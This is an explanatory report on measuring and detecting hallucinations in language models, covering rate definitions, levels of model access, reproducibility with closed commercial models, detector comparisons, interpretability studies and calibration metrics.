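# Black-box and white-box access in hallucination research: transparency and reproducibility when the model is a commercial one

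## What does a hallucination study measure, and what do black-box and white-box access mean?

Language models are the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A model hallucinates when it presents as fact a statement that is false or that is not supported by the source it was given. To measure how often this happens, researchers ask the model a large set of questions and grade its answers. The hallucination rate is the share of those answers, or of a stated subset of them, that are hallucinations.

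The researcher's access to the model determines what such a count can establish and whether anyone else can check it. With black-box access, the researcher can only send inputs and read the text that comes back. With white-box access, the researcher runs the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and can also read the internal steps of the computation. The strongest models are closed, meaning that outsiders can use them only through the owner's product or interface. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at the top of its revised overall index in October with a score of 58, while the best models with weights already available for download scored 32. Studying the strongest models therefore means measuring a system that a company runs on its own servers and can change at any time.

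### From a question to a grade

Artificial Analysis also runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, and has published the prompts and grading rules of its first version. That version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). An automated agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 drew the questions from authoritative publications and removed ambiguous ones. The questions were meant to be so hard that only an expert in the field would know the answers. For example, one asks for the higher heating value of coal coke, roughly the heat a ton gives off when burned, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place (the correct answer is 24.8).

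The model receives the question along with a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's text. The system prompt in AA-Omniscience tells the model to give only the answer, and that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. The model has no search tool or documents to consult. The same model would guess more often if the system prompt required an answer every time.

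Software then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns these, layer by layer, into long lists of numbers called hidden states, and uses the last of them to compute a probability for every possible next token. Suppose, with invented figures, that after the coke question the token "24" gets a probability of 50%, "28" gets 30%, and "I", the start of "I'm not certain", gets 20%. Suppose also that the first token determines the whole answer. Researchers usually work with the logarithms of such probabilities, or logprobs, which here are about −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61. The logprob of a longer answer is the sum of its tokens' logprobs.

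Decoding is the step that picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so this imaginary model would answer 24.8 every time and never hallucinate about coke. Sampling at temperature 1 draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and the same model would give a false answer in about three runs out of ten. The temperature divides the logprobs before the draw. At 0.5, the chance of "24" rises to about 66% and that of "28" falls to about 24%; at 2, the probabilities of the three options move closer together. A hallucination rate therefore depends on the model's settings, which outsiders often do not know. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues note in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) that greedy decoding is rare today even among downloadable models, and that providers of closed models generally do not state which decoding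 strategy they use.

The last component is the grader, the person or model that labels each answer. Jackson and colleagues chose a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash because its grades matched human grades better than those of three other models they tried. This grader sorts replies into four classes. For the coke question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct because it lacks the required detail, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the reply is that the model is not certain without checking a table, it counts as not attempted, or an abstention.

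The lines between these classes are judgment calls. Under the grader's instructions, "1.5" is incorrect when the reference answer is software version "1.5.0", and a reply that disclaims knowledge but then offers two names, one of them right, is an abstention. The instructions are also somewhat inconsistent, since "100.2 million" is correct when the reference answer is 100 million, but "28.1 million" is only partly correct when it is 28 million. A few such rulings will hardly change a rate computed over thousands of questions, but another team that wrote its own rules would be measuring something slightly different.

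### Three denominators

Write *c* for the number of correct answers, *p* for partly correct ones, *i* for incorrect ones and *a* for abstentions. Every hallucination rate on a test like this has *i* on top. What goes underneath varies:

- Over all questions, the rate is *i* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*). It tells how often the model gives a false answer on this set of questions.
- Over attempted questions, it is *i* / (*c* + *p* + *i*). It tells how far to trust an answer once the model has given one.
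- Over questions not answered correctly, it is *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*). It tells how often the model guesses wrongly in the cases where it fails to produce the right answer.

Artificial Analysis uses the last of these. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the current version, defines the hallucination rate as "the proportion of incorrect answers out of all non-correct responses". Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% in November 2026, with its effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it replies, at maximum. This means that of the questions Astra did not get right, it answered 59% wrongly and gave a partial answer or abstained on the rest, not that 59% of all its answers were false. Astra also had the second-highest share of correct answers among the models tested.

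The hallucination rate can depend heavily on which questions are in the denominator. A model that answers 99 out of 100 questions correctly and gets the last one wrong has a rate of 1% over all questions, 1% over attempted questions and 100% over questions not answered correctly. A model that abstains every time has a rate of 0% over all questions and over those not answered correctly, but its rate over attempted questions is undefined because it attempted none.

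When the firm reports both its own rate and accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, a reader can calculate the other two. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon an accuracy of 58% and a rate of 11%. That rate applies to the remaining 42% of questions, so it amounts to just under 5% of all questions. The table shows the same calculation for four other models. Its column for attempted questions excludes partly correct answers, and including them would lower those figures somewhat.

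| Model and date of result | Accuracy | False answers, over all questions | Over attempted questions | Over questions not answered correctly (as reported) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | 48% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, October 2026 | 58% | 5% | 7% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 63% | 19% | 23% | 51% |
| Grok 4, November 2025 | 39% | 39% | 50% | 64% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, November 2025 | 16% | 22% | 58% | 26% |

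The two oldest rows swap order depending on the measure. By the firm's rate, Claude 4.5 Haiku looked far more reliable than Grok 4 because it abstained so often. But when Haiku did answer, it was wrong more often than right, while Grok 4 was right as often as wrong. Both descriptions are accurate, and a reader who sees only "hallucination rate" in a headline cannot tell which one is meant.

A model's hallucination rate depends on the questions as much as on the formula. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published on September 30, Argon's hallucination rate, calculated over the questions it did not answer correctly, was 15%. Four weeks later it was 4%. In the meantime, the firm had released version 1.1 of the test, removing questions that had become too easy or were already public, adding new ones and repairing faulty ones. GPT-6 Astra's rate barely changed, falling from 51%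 to 50%. Argon's drop is unlikely to be due to chance, since Jackson and colleagues had run the original test ten times on a sample of models and found almost no variation in the overall score. The new questions may explain the drop, or Google may have changed the model or how it served it, but we can't tell which from the two percentages alone.

### False, or absent from the source

AA-Omniscience measures factual error, using a grader that compares each reply with a reference answer about the world. The other half of the definition of hallucination covers claims that the source text does not support. When a model summarizes a contract, for example, a sentence that the contract does not support is a hallucination even if it is true.

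An answer can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose a user pastes in a table that wrongly lists the heating value of coke as 26.0 and asks what the table gives. The answer "26.0" is faithful to the table but wrong about coke, while the correct value, 24.8, has no support in the table. Researchers have to decide in advance which standard the grader will apply. If they choose faithfulness, anyone checking the grades needs the source documents as well as the answers. Artificial Analysis also runs a faithfulness test, built on legal tasks from the company Harvey. Graders check each piece of work against the task's source documents and give no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion.

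A low rate on one standard is no evidence of a low rate on the other. A model may recall few facts on its own and still stick closely to a document it is given.

### Levels of access

Access to a model ranges from typing into a chat window to having everything that went into it, with several levels in between. An API, which appears in the second and third rows below, is an interface that lets a researcher's own program send requests to the company's machines.

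| Access | What the researcher sees | What the researcher controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chat product | The reply | The question and, in some products, a few preferences |
| API, text only | The reply, usually with a model name | The question, the researcher's own system prompt, some decoding settings |
| API with logprobs | The reply and the probabilities of some tokens | The same |
| Downloadable weights | All token probabilities and all hidden states | The exact version, the whole prompt, decoding, software and hardware |
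| Weights with training data and code | The same, plus what the model learned from and how | The same, plus training itself, given enough computing power |

The first two rows are black-box access. At either level, a researcher who asks about coke and reads "28.0" cannot tell whether the model gave that answer a probability of 90% or 30%. Asking the model how sure it is does not solve this because, as Michaelov and colleagues point out, the confidence a model states in words is not guaranteed to match the probabilities it computed.

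The two rows differ, though, in how much the researcher controls. In a chat product, the company usually places a hidden system prompt before the question, and small differences in a prompt can change the output substantially. Michaelov and colleagues named Claude as one of the few chat products whose provider discloses any of this text. An API lets the researcher write the system prompt, but other components, such as filters or a search tool, may still come between the question and the model. The output is also not fully deterministic. Some models are unavailable to most researchers even through an API. When Artificial Analysis first published a rate for Gemini 4 Argon, Google was offering the model only to selected users.

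Access that includes logprobs is gray-box. With logprobs, the researcher in the coke example would see that "24" was the more likely start to the answer and that the false answer came from randomly sampling a less likely one. Detectors, which score the risk that an answer is a hallucination, can use these probabilities and the hidden states that white-box access adds.

"Open-weight" describes the fourth row. Michaelov and colleagues use the term only for models whose complete weights and tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens) are available, along with a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. A researcher's own copy of such a model stays the same whatever the developer does later, and it comes with no hidden prompt. The term is commonly used more loosely. For example, in October 2026 Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro as the top open-weights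 model while noting that its weights had not yet been released.

Even in the strict sense, white-box access does not make a model fully open, because the training data may remain secret. With the weights, a researcher can trace how a model arrives at "28.0" for the heating value of coke, but cannot tell whether the training text contained that wrong figure, the right one, or nothing on the subject. Each would be a different cause of the same hallucination. Without the data, it is also hard to rule out that the test questions appeared in the training text. For this reason, Michaelov and colleagues say that open weights are only "sometimes" enough for research into a model's inner mechanisms, though they consider them sufficient for measuring and comparing what models do.

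### Reanalysis, rerun and replication

Other researchers can check a published hallucination rate in three ways, and each needs different things from the original team.

A reanalysis uses the model's saved replies. Researchers grade them again or recompute the hallucination rate, then check whether the result matches the original. This works equally well for closed and open models, even after the company has withdrawn the model, provided the original team kept and released the replies.

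A rerun produces the outputs again with the same model, questions and code. An outsider cannot fully rerun the current AA-Omniscience because its 3,000 questions, which each model answers once, are all private, according to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' account of its methods. Developers could otherwise train on the questions and spoil the test. The firm has released a public subset, and across 86 models the overall scores on public and private questions correlated at 0.991. Anyone who can still reach the same model can therefore do a rough rerun.

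A replication tests the claim with new materials or other models. If Claude models abstain more readily than their rivals, another team should find the same result with new questions. A replication can succeed even when a rerun is impossible, but if it fails, the cause could just as easily be the new questions as an error in the original result.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the professional society for computing, officially defines the terms differently. Reproducibility means that a different team obtains the result with "the same measuring system, under the same operating conditions", which in computational work means using the original authors' materials. Replicability means that a different team obtains it with a different measuring system and its own materials. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025)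 tried to repeat software-engineering studies that relied on OpenAI's models and found that their work fitted neither definition. It was not a replication because they had all or part of the original code, and they could not call it a reproduction because the models might have changed since the first experiments. They used the two words interchangeably.

To apply the ACM's definitions, a team must know whether its measuring system is the same as before, but with a closed model only the owner can know that. If a rerun of the coke question returns "28.0" where the first team recorded "24.8", the first team may have made a mistake, the model may have sampled different tokens, or the company may have put another model behind the same name.

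## What can each level of access reveal about hallucination?

A grader needs a reference answer or a source document to label a reply as a hallucination. Most replies come with neither, so researchers use detectors to estimate the risk of hallucination from the text alone, from token probabilities or from hidden states, depending on their access to the model.

The usual measure of a detector is its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random hallucinated answer as riskier than a random correct one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. AUROC only measures ranking, so even a detector with a high AUROC may need separate calibration before its scores can be used as probabilities.

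In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) programmed 16 detectors from all three levels of access and ran them on the same answers. The step-by-step descriptions below follow their versions, except where those versions depart from the original methods.

### Text alone

The simplest way to detect hallucination is to ask the model how sure it is. If the model answered the coke question with "28.0", the researcher sends the question and answer back to it and instructs it to reply only with a number between 0 and 1. If the reply is 0.8, the risk score is 0.2. This method requires only one very short extra reply, but on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, stated confidence had an average AUROC of just 58%.

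Comparing repeated answers worked better, at 68% to 69% on the same model. SelfCheckGPT, a well-known method of this kind, assumes that a model will repeat what it knows and vary what it makes up. One version works as follows:

1. The researcher samples five more answers to the same question at temperature 1.
2. Software splits the main answer into sentences.
3. A small separate language model, trained to judge whether one text contradicts another, estimates for each sentence the probability that each of the five samples contradicts it.
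4. Software averages these probabilities over the five samples. The highest average for any sentence is the risk score of the whole answer.

Suppose the main answer is "28.0" and the samples are "24.8", "28.0", "24.8", "26.5" and "24.8". If the contradiction probability is 0.95 for each sample that differs from the main answer and 0.05 for each that matches, the score is (4 × 0.95 + 0.05) / 5 = 0.77. If the main answer were "24.8", the score would be 0.41.

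Any detector that relies on disagreement between samples can miss an error that the model repeats every time. If the training text consistently gave the wrong value for coke, all six answers might be "28.0" and the score would be close to zero.

### Adding token probabilities

Perplexity is a gray-box score that needs only one answer. It is exp(−*m*), where *m* is the average logprob of the answer's tokens. In the earlier coke example, the first token of "28.0" had a probability of 30% and determined the rest. If the tokenizer splits the answer into "28", "." and "0", the logprobs are −1.20, 0 and 0, their average is −0.40, and the perplexity is 1.49. The perplexity of "24.8", whose first token had a probability of 50%, is 1.26, so the false answer, "28.0", gets the higher risk score. When an API returns logprobs, calculating perplexity takes almost no extra work.

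But perplexity depends on wording as well as content. A model might split its probability between "24.8", "about 24.8 million Btu" and "The value is 24.8", which makes each look less certain even though all three mean the same thing. Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping answers by meaning. The researcher samples several answers, and a separate language model puts two in the same group only if each implies the other. If *p* is a group's share of the total probability, the semantic entropy is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over all groups. It is zero when every answer means the same thing and rises as the probability spreads across more meanings.

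Suppose seven of ten sampled answers mean 24.8, two mean 28.0 and one means 26.5. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the three −p ln p terms are about 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23. They sum to a semantic entropy of about 0.80 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30 nats.

This calculation only counted answers. The gray-box version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it. If the weighted shares of the three groups were 90%, 8% and 2%, the entropy would fall to 0.38 nats. The code by Li and colleagues uses these weights when they are available and otherwise counts every answer equally. The counting version works on any chat product that lets a researcher ask the same question ten times, so semantic entropy can be either a black-box or a gray-box method.

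A commercial model's level of access also depends on what its provider chooses to return. For *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) could get logprobs for the most likely tokens from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families, which didn't provide any to users. Without logprobs, a researcher can't compute a model's perplexity but can still count the distinct meanings among its sampled answers.

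### Hidden states

White-box detectors often use a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's hidden states as its input. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) sets out the simplest kind. The researcher runs the question and answer through the model without changing its weights, and picks the hidden state **u** at one layer and one token. The probe multiplies each number in **u** by a weight of its own, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

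risk = σ(**w** · **u**), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)).

The probe learns the weights **w** from answers already labeled correct or hallucinated. A probe on the last token before the answer can estimate the risk of hallucination before the model has written anything, while a probe near the end of the answer can also use what the model wrote.

SAPLMA replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network. MIND also uses a neural network, which takes as input the last layer's hidden state at the answer's final token and the average of that layer's hidden states over all the answer's tokens. The original MIND method produced its own training labels, but Li and colleagues trained it on graded answers because that procedure depended on a particular setting.

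Semantic entropy probes were originally designed to predict semantic entropy from a single answer. The researcher computes semantic entropy by repeated sampling on a set of training questions, then trains the probe to predict those values. The trained probe doesn't require repeated sampling for each new question. *CHORD* (2026), a study of detection across models, uses the probes this way. Li and colleagues instead trained theirs on labels of correct and hallucinated answers, so their result for this detector doesn't test the original idea.

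A probe normally works only on the model it was trained on. It has one weight for each number in the hidden state, and *CHORD* points out that different models can have hidden states of different lengths.

### How much does deeper access help?

Scores from separate papers can't show what each level of access reveals, because the papers use different models, questions and definitions of an error. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, give an example in which the same prediction of a hallucination's location scores between 0.27 and 1.00, depending on the unit of text that annotators marked and its accompanying metric.

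Li and colleagues removed much of this variation. They ran four open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on 17 datasets that cover factual questions, document-based answers, summaries, mathematics, code and software tool use. For each question they saved a main answer, five more samples, the token probabilities and the hidden states, so every detector scored the same answers. A commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, graded the answers, and the team excluded abstentions from scoring.

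The table gives the average AUROC over the datasets, in percent, for each family of detectors. The best detector in each family is in brackets.

| Model | Black-box | Gray-box | White-box | Weakest white-box detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.07 (69.25) | 66.47 (68.41) | 65.91 (75.45) | 56.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.64 (71.93) | 67.76 (73.19) | 69.05 (78.42) | 57.40 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.56 (62.48) | 64.61 (71.77) | 64.97 (75.68) | 58.54 |
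| Qwen3-14B | 61.79 (62.72) | 65.16 (70.59) | 65.75 (75.67) | 57.92 |

On all four models, the best detector was SAPLMA or MIND, both of which use hidden states, and it scored four to six points higher than the best detector that did not use them. Judged by the averages, access to hidden states seems to bring little benefit, and on Llama-3.2-3B the white-box family even comes last by a fraction of a point, but these averages combine very different methods. On that model, MIND scored 75.45, while CCS, which searches for a pattern in pairs of contrasting hidden states without using labels, scored 56.67. The best scores are the more useful comparison because a researcher with white-box access can choose MIND over CCS and can also run every black-box and gray-box detector.

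It is harder to tell how much of this lead comes from the hidden states. SAPLMA and MIND were trained on labeled answers to the same kinds of questions as in the test, while none of the black-box or gray-box detectors were. A fairer comparison would include a classifier that is trained on the same labels but uses only the text. Training on labels also didn't guarantee a high score, since ICR Probe, another supervised white-box detector, scored only 58.73 on Llama-3.2-3B.

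The probes also seem to need many labels. Li and colleagues ran a separate, smaller test on four of the datasets, with at most 100 examples from each, which left about 60 for training. In that test, SAPLMA's AUROC was 58% and MIND's was 63%, compared with about 72% for both on the same datasets in the full evaluation. Perplexity, which needs no training, scored 77% in the small test. These figures are rough because each dataset had only about 20 test answers, but they suggest that a team with few graded answers may do better with a simpler method.

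Sampling is slow. In the same test, the SelfCheckGPT detectors took over 440 seconds per 100 examples, almost all of it spent generating the extra answers, while perplexity took less than five seconds. A researcher using a commercial model would also have to pay for those answers.

The ranking also changes with the task. On summaries, the highest score across the four models was 69.98%, from the contradiction-checking version of SelfCheckGPT, which needs only text. On tool use, SAPLMA reached 93% with Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues also tested the much larger Llama-3.3-70B on seven datasets. A white-box detector came first on every one, though by less than a point on two.

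The scoring makes weak detectors look better than they are. Li and colleagues used the test answers to decide whether a detector's high or low scores count as risky, so a detector that ranks answers backwards, with an AUROC of 45%, appears in the results at 55%. This raises the family averages more than the best scores. The benchmark also includes no closed models, so it doesn't measure how well black-box detectors work on them.

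### Using an open model to score a closed one's text

A researcher who cannot see GPT-4's hidden states can still run its answers through an open-weight model and use that model's hidden states. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, did this with seven small models. Each one processed a source document, a question and another model's answer, and a classifier scored the answer using measurements of the small model's internal activity. The most useful measurements concerned attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. One example is how strongly the answer's tokens drew on the source.

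The classifier reached AUROCs of 81% to 84% on RAGTruth, a collection of document-based answers by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and four open models. On GPT-4's answers alone, the two best small models both reached 85%. Size mattered little, even though the largest of the seven had 18 times as many parameters as the smallest. But the classifier was trained on labeled answers from RAGTruth, and one of its inputs was the output of a separate hallucination classifier. On a collection not used in training, the AUROC was 73% to 77%.

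This approach suits checking faithfulness because the open model receives both the source and the answer as input. For a factual question without a source, such as the one about coke, its hidden states reflect what the open model learned in training. If it never learned the heating value, those states provide little basis for telling "24.8" from "28.0", even if the closed model did learn it.

Other methods work without a source document. In *Sample Transform Cost-Based Training-Free Hallucination Detector for Large Language Models*, Ding, Hu and Fan (2026) propose sampling several answers from the closed model and running each through an open model as if the open model had written it. The risk score is the average distance between the resulting sets of hidden states. The method needs no labels, but like SelfCheckGPT it would miss an error that the closed model repeats.

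Wilson and Akrout (2026), in *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction*, need only one answer from a model to test it for hallucination. They use an open model to convert the answer's tokens into a sequence of vectors, then compare how well two equations predict that sequence, one fitted to correct answers and the other to hallucinated answers. Refitting the equations requires labeled examples (2,000 entries in their test on summaries).

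An open model is a better guide to what a closed model will answer than to why it gives that answer. Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven open and closed models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They measured how strongly each model favored yes over no, then removed one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how far this preference moved. For a typical pair of one open and one closed model, the open model's preferences accounted for 67% of the variation in the closed model's (*r*² = 0.669). For the effects of removing sentences, the figure was 40% (*r*² = 0.404).

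Even the 67% partly reflects agreement on the right answer. For GPT-4o and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the overall figure was 66%, but it fell to 42% on questions whose correct answer was yes and 35% on those whose correct answer was no. BoolQ does not measure hallucination directly, but the same gap would matter to anyone trying to explain a closed model's errors by studying an open one.

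A small model's attention may help flag an unsupported sentence, as it did for Singh and colleagues, without showing why GPT-4 wrote it. Attention patterns were very similar across the open models, but they predicted almost nothing about which sentences changed a model's answer.

### Testing why a model hallucinates

A probe that predicts hallucinations shows that the hidden states contain information related to them, but not that the model uses that information. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that intervening, by changing an internal feature and measuring the effect on the output, supports a stronger claim. Black-box researchers can also run experiments by changing the prompt, as Chlenski and colleagues did, but testing a cause inside the model requires white-box access.

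Work on "hallucination neurons" shows why the distinction matters. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons, the individual units in its layers, were enough to predict many of its hallucinations. In Llama-3.3-70B, a classifier using these neurons correctly judged 83% of answers to trivia questions, against 68% for one using the same number of random neurons. Amplifying the hallucination neurons generally made models more willing to accept false premises, give in to mistaken objections and follow harmful instructions.

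These experiments measured compliance. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested factual questions on three models and found that switching off such neurons changed the hallucination rate by only about 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) found that suppressing them shifted accuracy more than suppressing random neurons. But the selected neurons only represented larger groups that carried similar information, and they partly differed between datasets. The evidence that these neurons predict hallucination is much stronger than the evidence that they cause it.

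*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) copied a hidden state from a run in which the model answered correctly into a run of the same prompt that had led to a hallucination. This produced a correct answer in 33% of trials, compared with 10% from sampling again and 13% when the copied state came from a different prompt. The 33% figure comes from only 24 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be between 18% and 53%.

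Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied a more specific question: why do models answer when they should abstain? They used ten open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and three datasets that include unanswerable questions. Some of these have no known answer, while others come with a document that lacks the necessary information. Just before the model produced its first token, the researchers calculated a margin:

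Δ = (score of the likeliest token that starts an answer) − (score of the likeliest token that starts an abstention).

The scores are logits, which the model converts into probabilities. The difference between two logits equals the difference between their logprobs, so the margin in the coke example is −0.69 − (−1.61) = 0.92. A positive margin means the model favors answering, and the margin's sign matched what the models then did in 97.6% of cases. The margin tended to be lower for unanswerable questions, so the models' hidden states contained some indication that there was no answer, but it was still zero or higher on 27% of those questions.

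To find out which parts of a model produce this margin, the researchers attached a dial to every attention head and every feed-forward block, the two main kinds of component in each layer. A dial at 0 switches a component off, and a dial at 1 leaves it fully on. An algorithm set the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, once with pressure to turn everything on and once with pressure to turn everything off. Most dials moved in the direction of the pressure, but a median of 5.2% of components stayed on or off despite it, and the researchers call these the commit-abstain circuit. They classed components that stayed on as promoting commitment (answering) and components that stayed off as promoting abstention. The classes reflect how a component's contribution differs between the two kinds of question, so a component need not promote the same outcome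 every time.

Across the models, components in earlier layers built up a bias toward answering, and components in later layers counteracted it, often too weakly to reverse it. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that such hallucinations are a failure of control rather than of knowledge. In their own experiments, amplifying the commitment components tenfold almost eliminated wrongful abstentions, but amplifying the abstention components even a thousandfold left the number of wrongful answers largely unchanged. This complicates their account, because strengthening the late signal should have reduced wrongful answers if the signal were merely too weak.

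The circuit was still useful for deciding when to abstain. A small classifier trained on its activity was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the model's own margin at choosing between answering and abstaining, and the researchers reproduced the gain on models of 27 to 35 billion parameters. But the coke question has an answer, and a model that has learned the wrong figure may hallucinate for other reasons. Outsiders also cannot check whether GPT-6.2 Astra has a similar circuit, because they cannot switch its components on and off.

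## How is a model's confidence calibrated, and what is needed to check it?

A detector can rank answers perfectly and still give wrong probabilities. Suppose it gives every correct answer a confidence of 0.98 and every hallucination a confidence of 0.97, where confidence is 1 minus the risk score. Its AUROC is 100%, but the answers it gives a 97% chance of being right are all wrong.

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. For example, about nine in ten of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. A law firm that wants to see only answers with less than a 10% risk of error needs calibrated confidence, because it can't find that cutoff from a ranking of the answers alone.

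### Two measures of calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|,

where *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in bin *b* and *N* is the total.

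Suppose a model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.9, of which 70 are right, and 100 with a confidence of 0.6, of which 55 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0.05. Each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125.

The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.9, a correct answer adds 0.01 and a wrong one adds 0.81, so the first group averages 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. The second group also averages 0.25, so the model scores the same as if it had given every answer a confidence of 0.5.

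A low ECE can be misleading on its own. The model got 125 of the 200 answers right, so a constant confidence of 0.625 would bring the ECE to zero without separating right answers from wrong ones, and would give a Brier score of 0.234. Changing confidences of 0.9 to 0.70 and those of 0.6 to 0.55 also brings the ECE to zero, but gives a slightly better Brier score of 0.229 because the two groups remain distinct. This second correction leaves the AUROC at 58% because it doesn't change the order of the answers.

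The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets the best expected score by giving the true probability of being right. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses this principle to train models to state their confidence. A model with a 0.667 chance of being right should learn to write "67%".

### From raw scores to a threshold

Researchers can also correct confidence from outside, without changing the model. The process has five steps, and an outsider needs something from each:

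1. The researcher grades a set of the model's answers and divides them into a fitting set and a test set. An outsider needs a file with every question, answer and label, and the set it belongs to. The file should include abstentions even if the study excludes them from scoring, as Li and colleagues did in their comparison of detectors.
2. The researcher computes a confidence score for each answer. The file needs the uncorrected score, along with the exact prompt or formula behind it. If the score comes from logprobs, the file should include the logprobs themselves.
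3. The researcher uses the fitting set to find a correction. Temperature scaling converts each confidence *c* to its log-odds, ln(*c* / (1 − *c*)), divides by a single number *T* and converts the result back. In the example above, the best fit is a *T* of about 2.57, which changes 0.9 to 0.70 and 0.6 to 0.54. Isotonic regression instead fits a series of steps that never go down as confidence rises, here 0.55 and 0.70. It can fit more complicated patterns but needs more labels to avoid fitting noise. An outsider needs *T* or the list of steps.
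4. The researcher chooses a confidence threshold below which the system abstains. It is usually the lowest value that keeps the error rate over attempted questions under a target. In the example, even the more confident group is wrong 30% of the time, so no threshold could achieve 10%. The study should give the threshold, the target and the denominator of the error rate.
5. The researcher applies the same correction and threshold to the test set. The study should report the ECE, the Brier score, the error rate and the share of questions attempted, and release the scores and labels for every test answer.

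The *T* in step 3 changes the confidence score after the model has answered, so it is separate from the decoding temperature. Neither *T* nor isotonic regression can turn a poor ranking into a good one, though isotonic regression may merge neighboring scores into ties.

With these files, an outsider can recompute everything from *T* to the final error rate without access to the model. This reanalysis can reveal a wrong label or a faulty formula, but it can't confirm that the scores came from the model named in the study.

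The result also applies only to questions like those tested. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model learns how people express confidence rather than how often they are right when they express it, and notes that self-assessment gets worse on unfamiliar material. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) measured confidence based on agreement between repeated answers and reports an ECE of 0.176 on familiar kinds of questions and 0.305 on unfamiliar ones. Extra training to improve calibration lowered these to 0.097 and 0.182, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

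### Stated and computed confidence

Step 2 allows several kinds of confidence score. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes token probabilities, confidence stated in words, and behavior such as hedging or refusing to answer. A model can be well calibrated on one and poorly calibrated on another, so researchers have to say which kind they tested.

Early work suggested that post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, damaged the calibration of token probabilities. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before post-training and much less so afterward. The same year, Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence could be better calibrated than probabilities in models trained on human feedback. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes that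 stated confidence was still too high when researchers simply asked for it. By 2024, other researchers had found token probabilities more reliable on less common questions.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, showed that such comparisons depend heavily on the text that comes before the answer when the researcher reads its probability, a detail that studies don't always report. They used five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions, for 20 combinations. For each question, they kept the answer, its label and its stated confidence fixed and computed the answer's token probabilities in three contexts. One was the original prompt, which had asked for a guess and the probability that it was correct. The other two contained only the question and differed in where "Answer:" appeared. This difference changed the results little, so the table below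 shows only one of the two.

Their token score is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, or 1 divided by the answer's perplexity. In the earlier coke example, "28.0" had a probability of 30% but would get a token score of 0.67, because its second and third tokens were certain once the model had chosen the first. There is no reason to expect a score like this to match the share of correct answers until someone adjusts it to do so.

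| Score | Average score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | – | 0.433 | 70% |
| Token score after the bare question | 0.149 | 0.309 | 57% |
| Token score after the original prompt | 0.732 | 0.308 | 76% |

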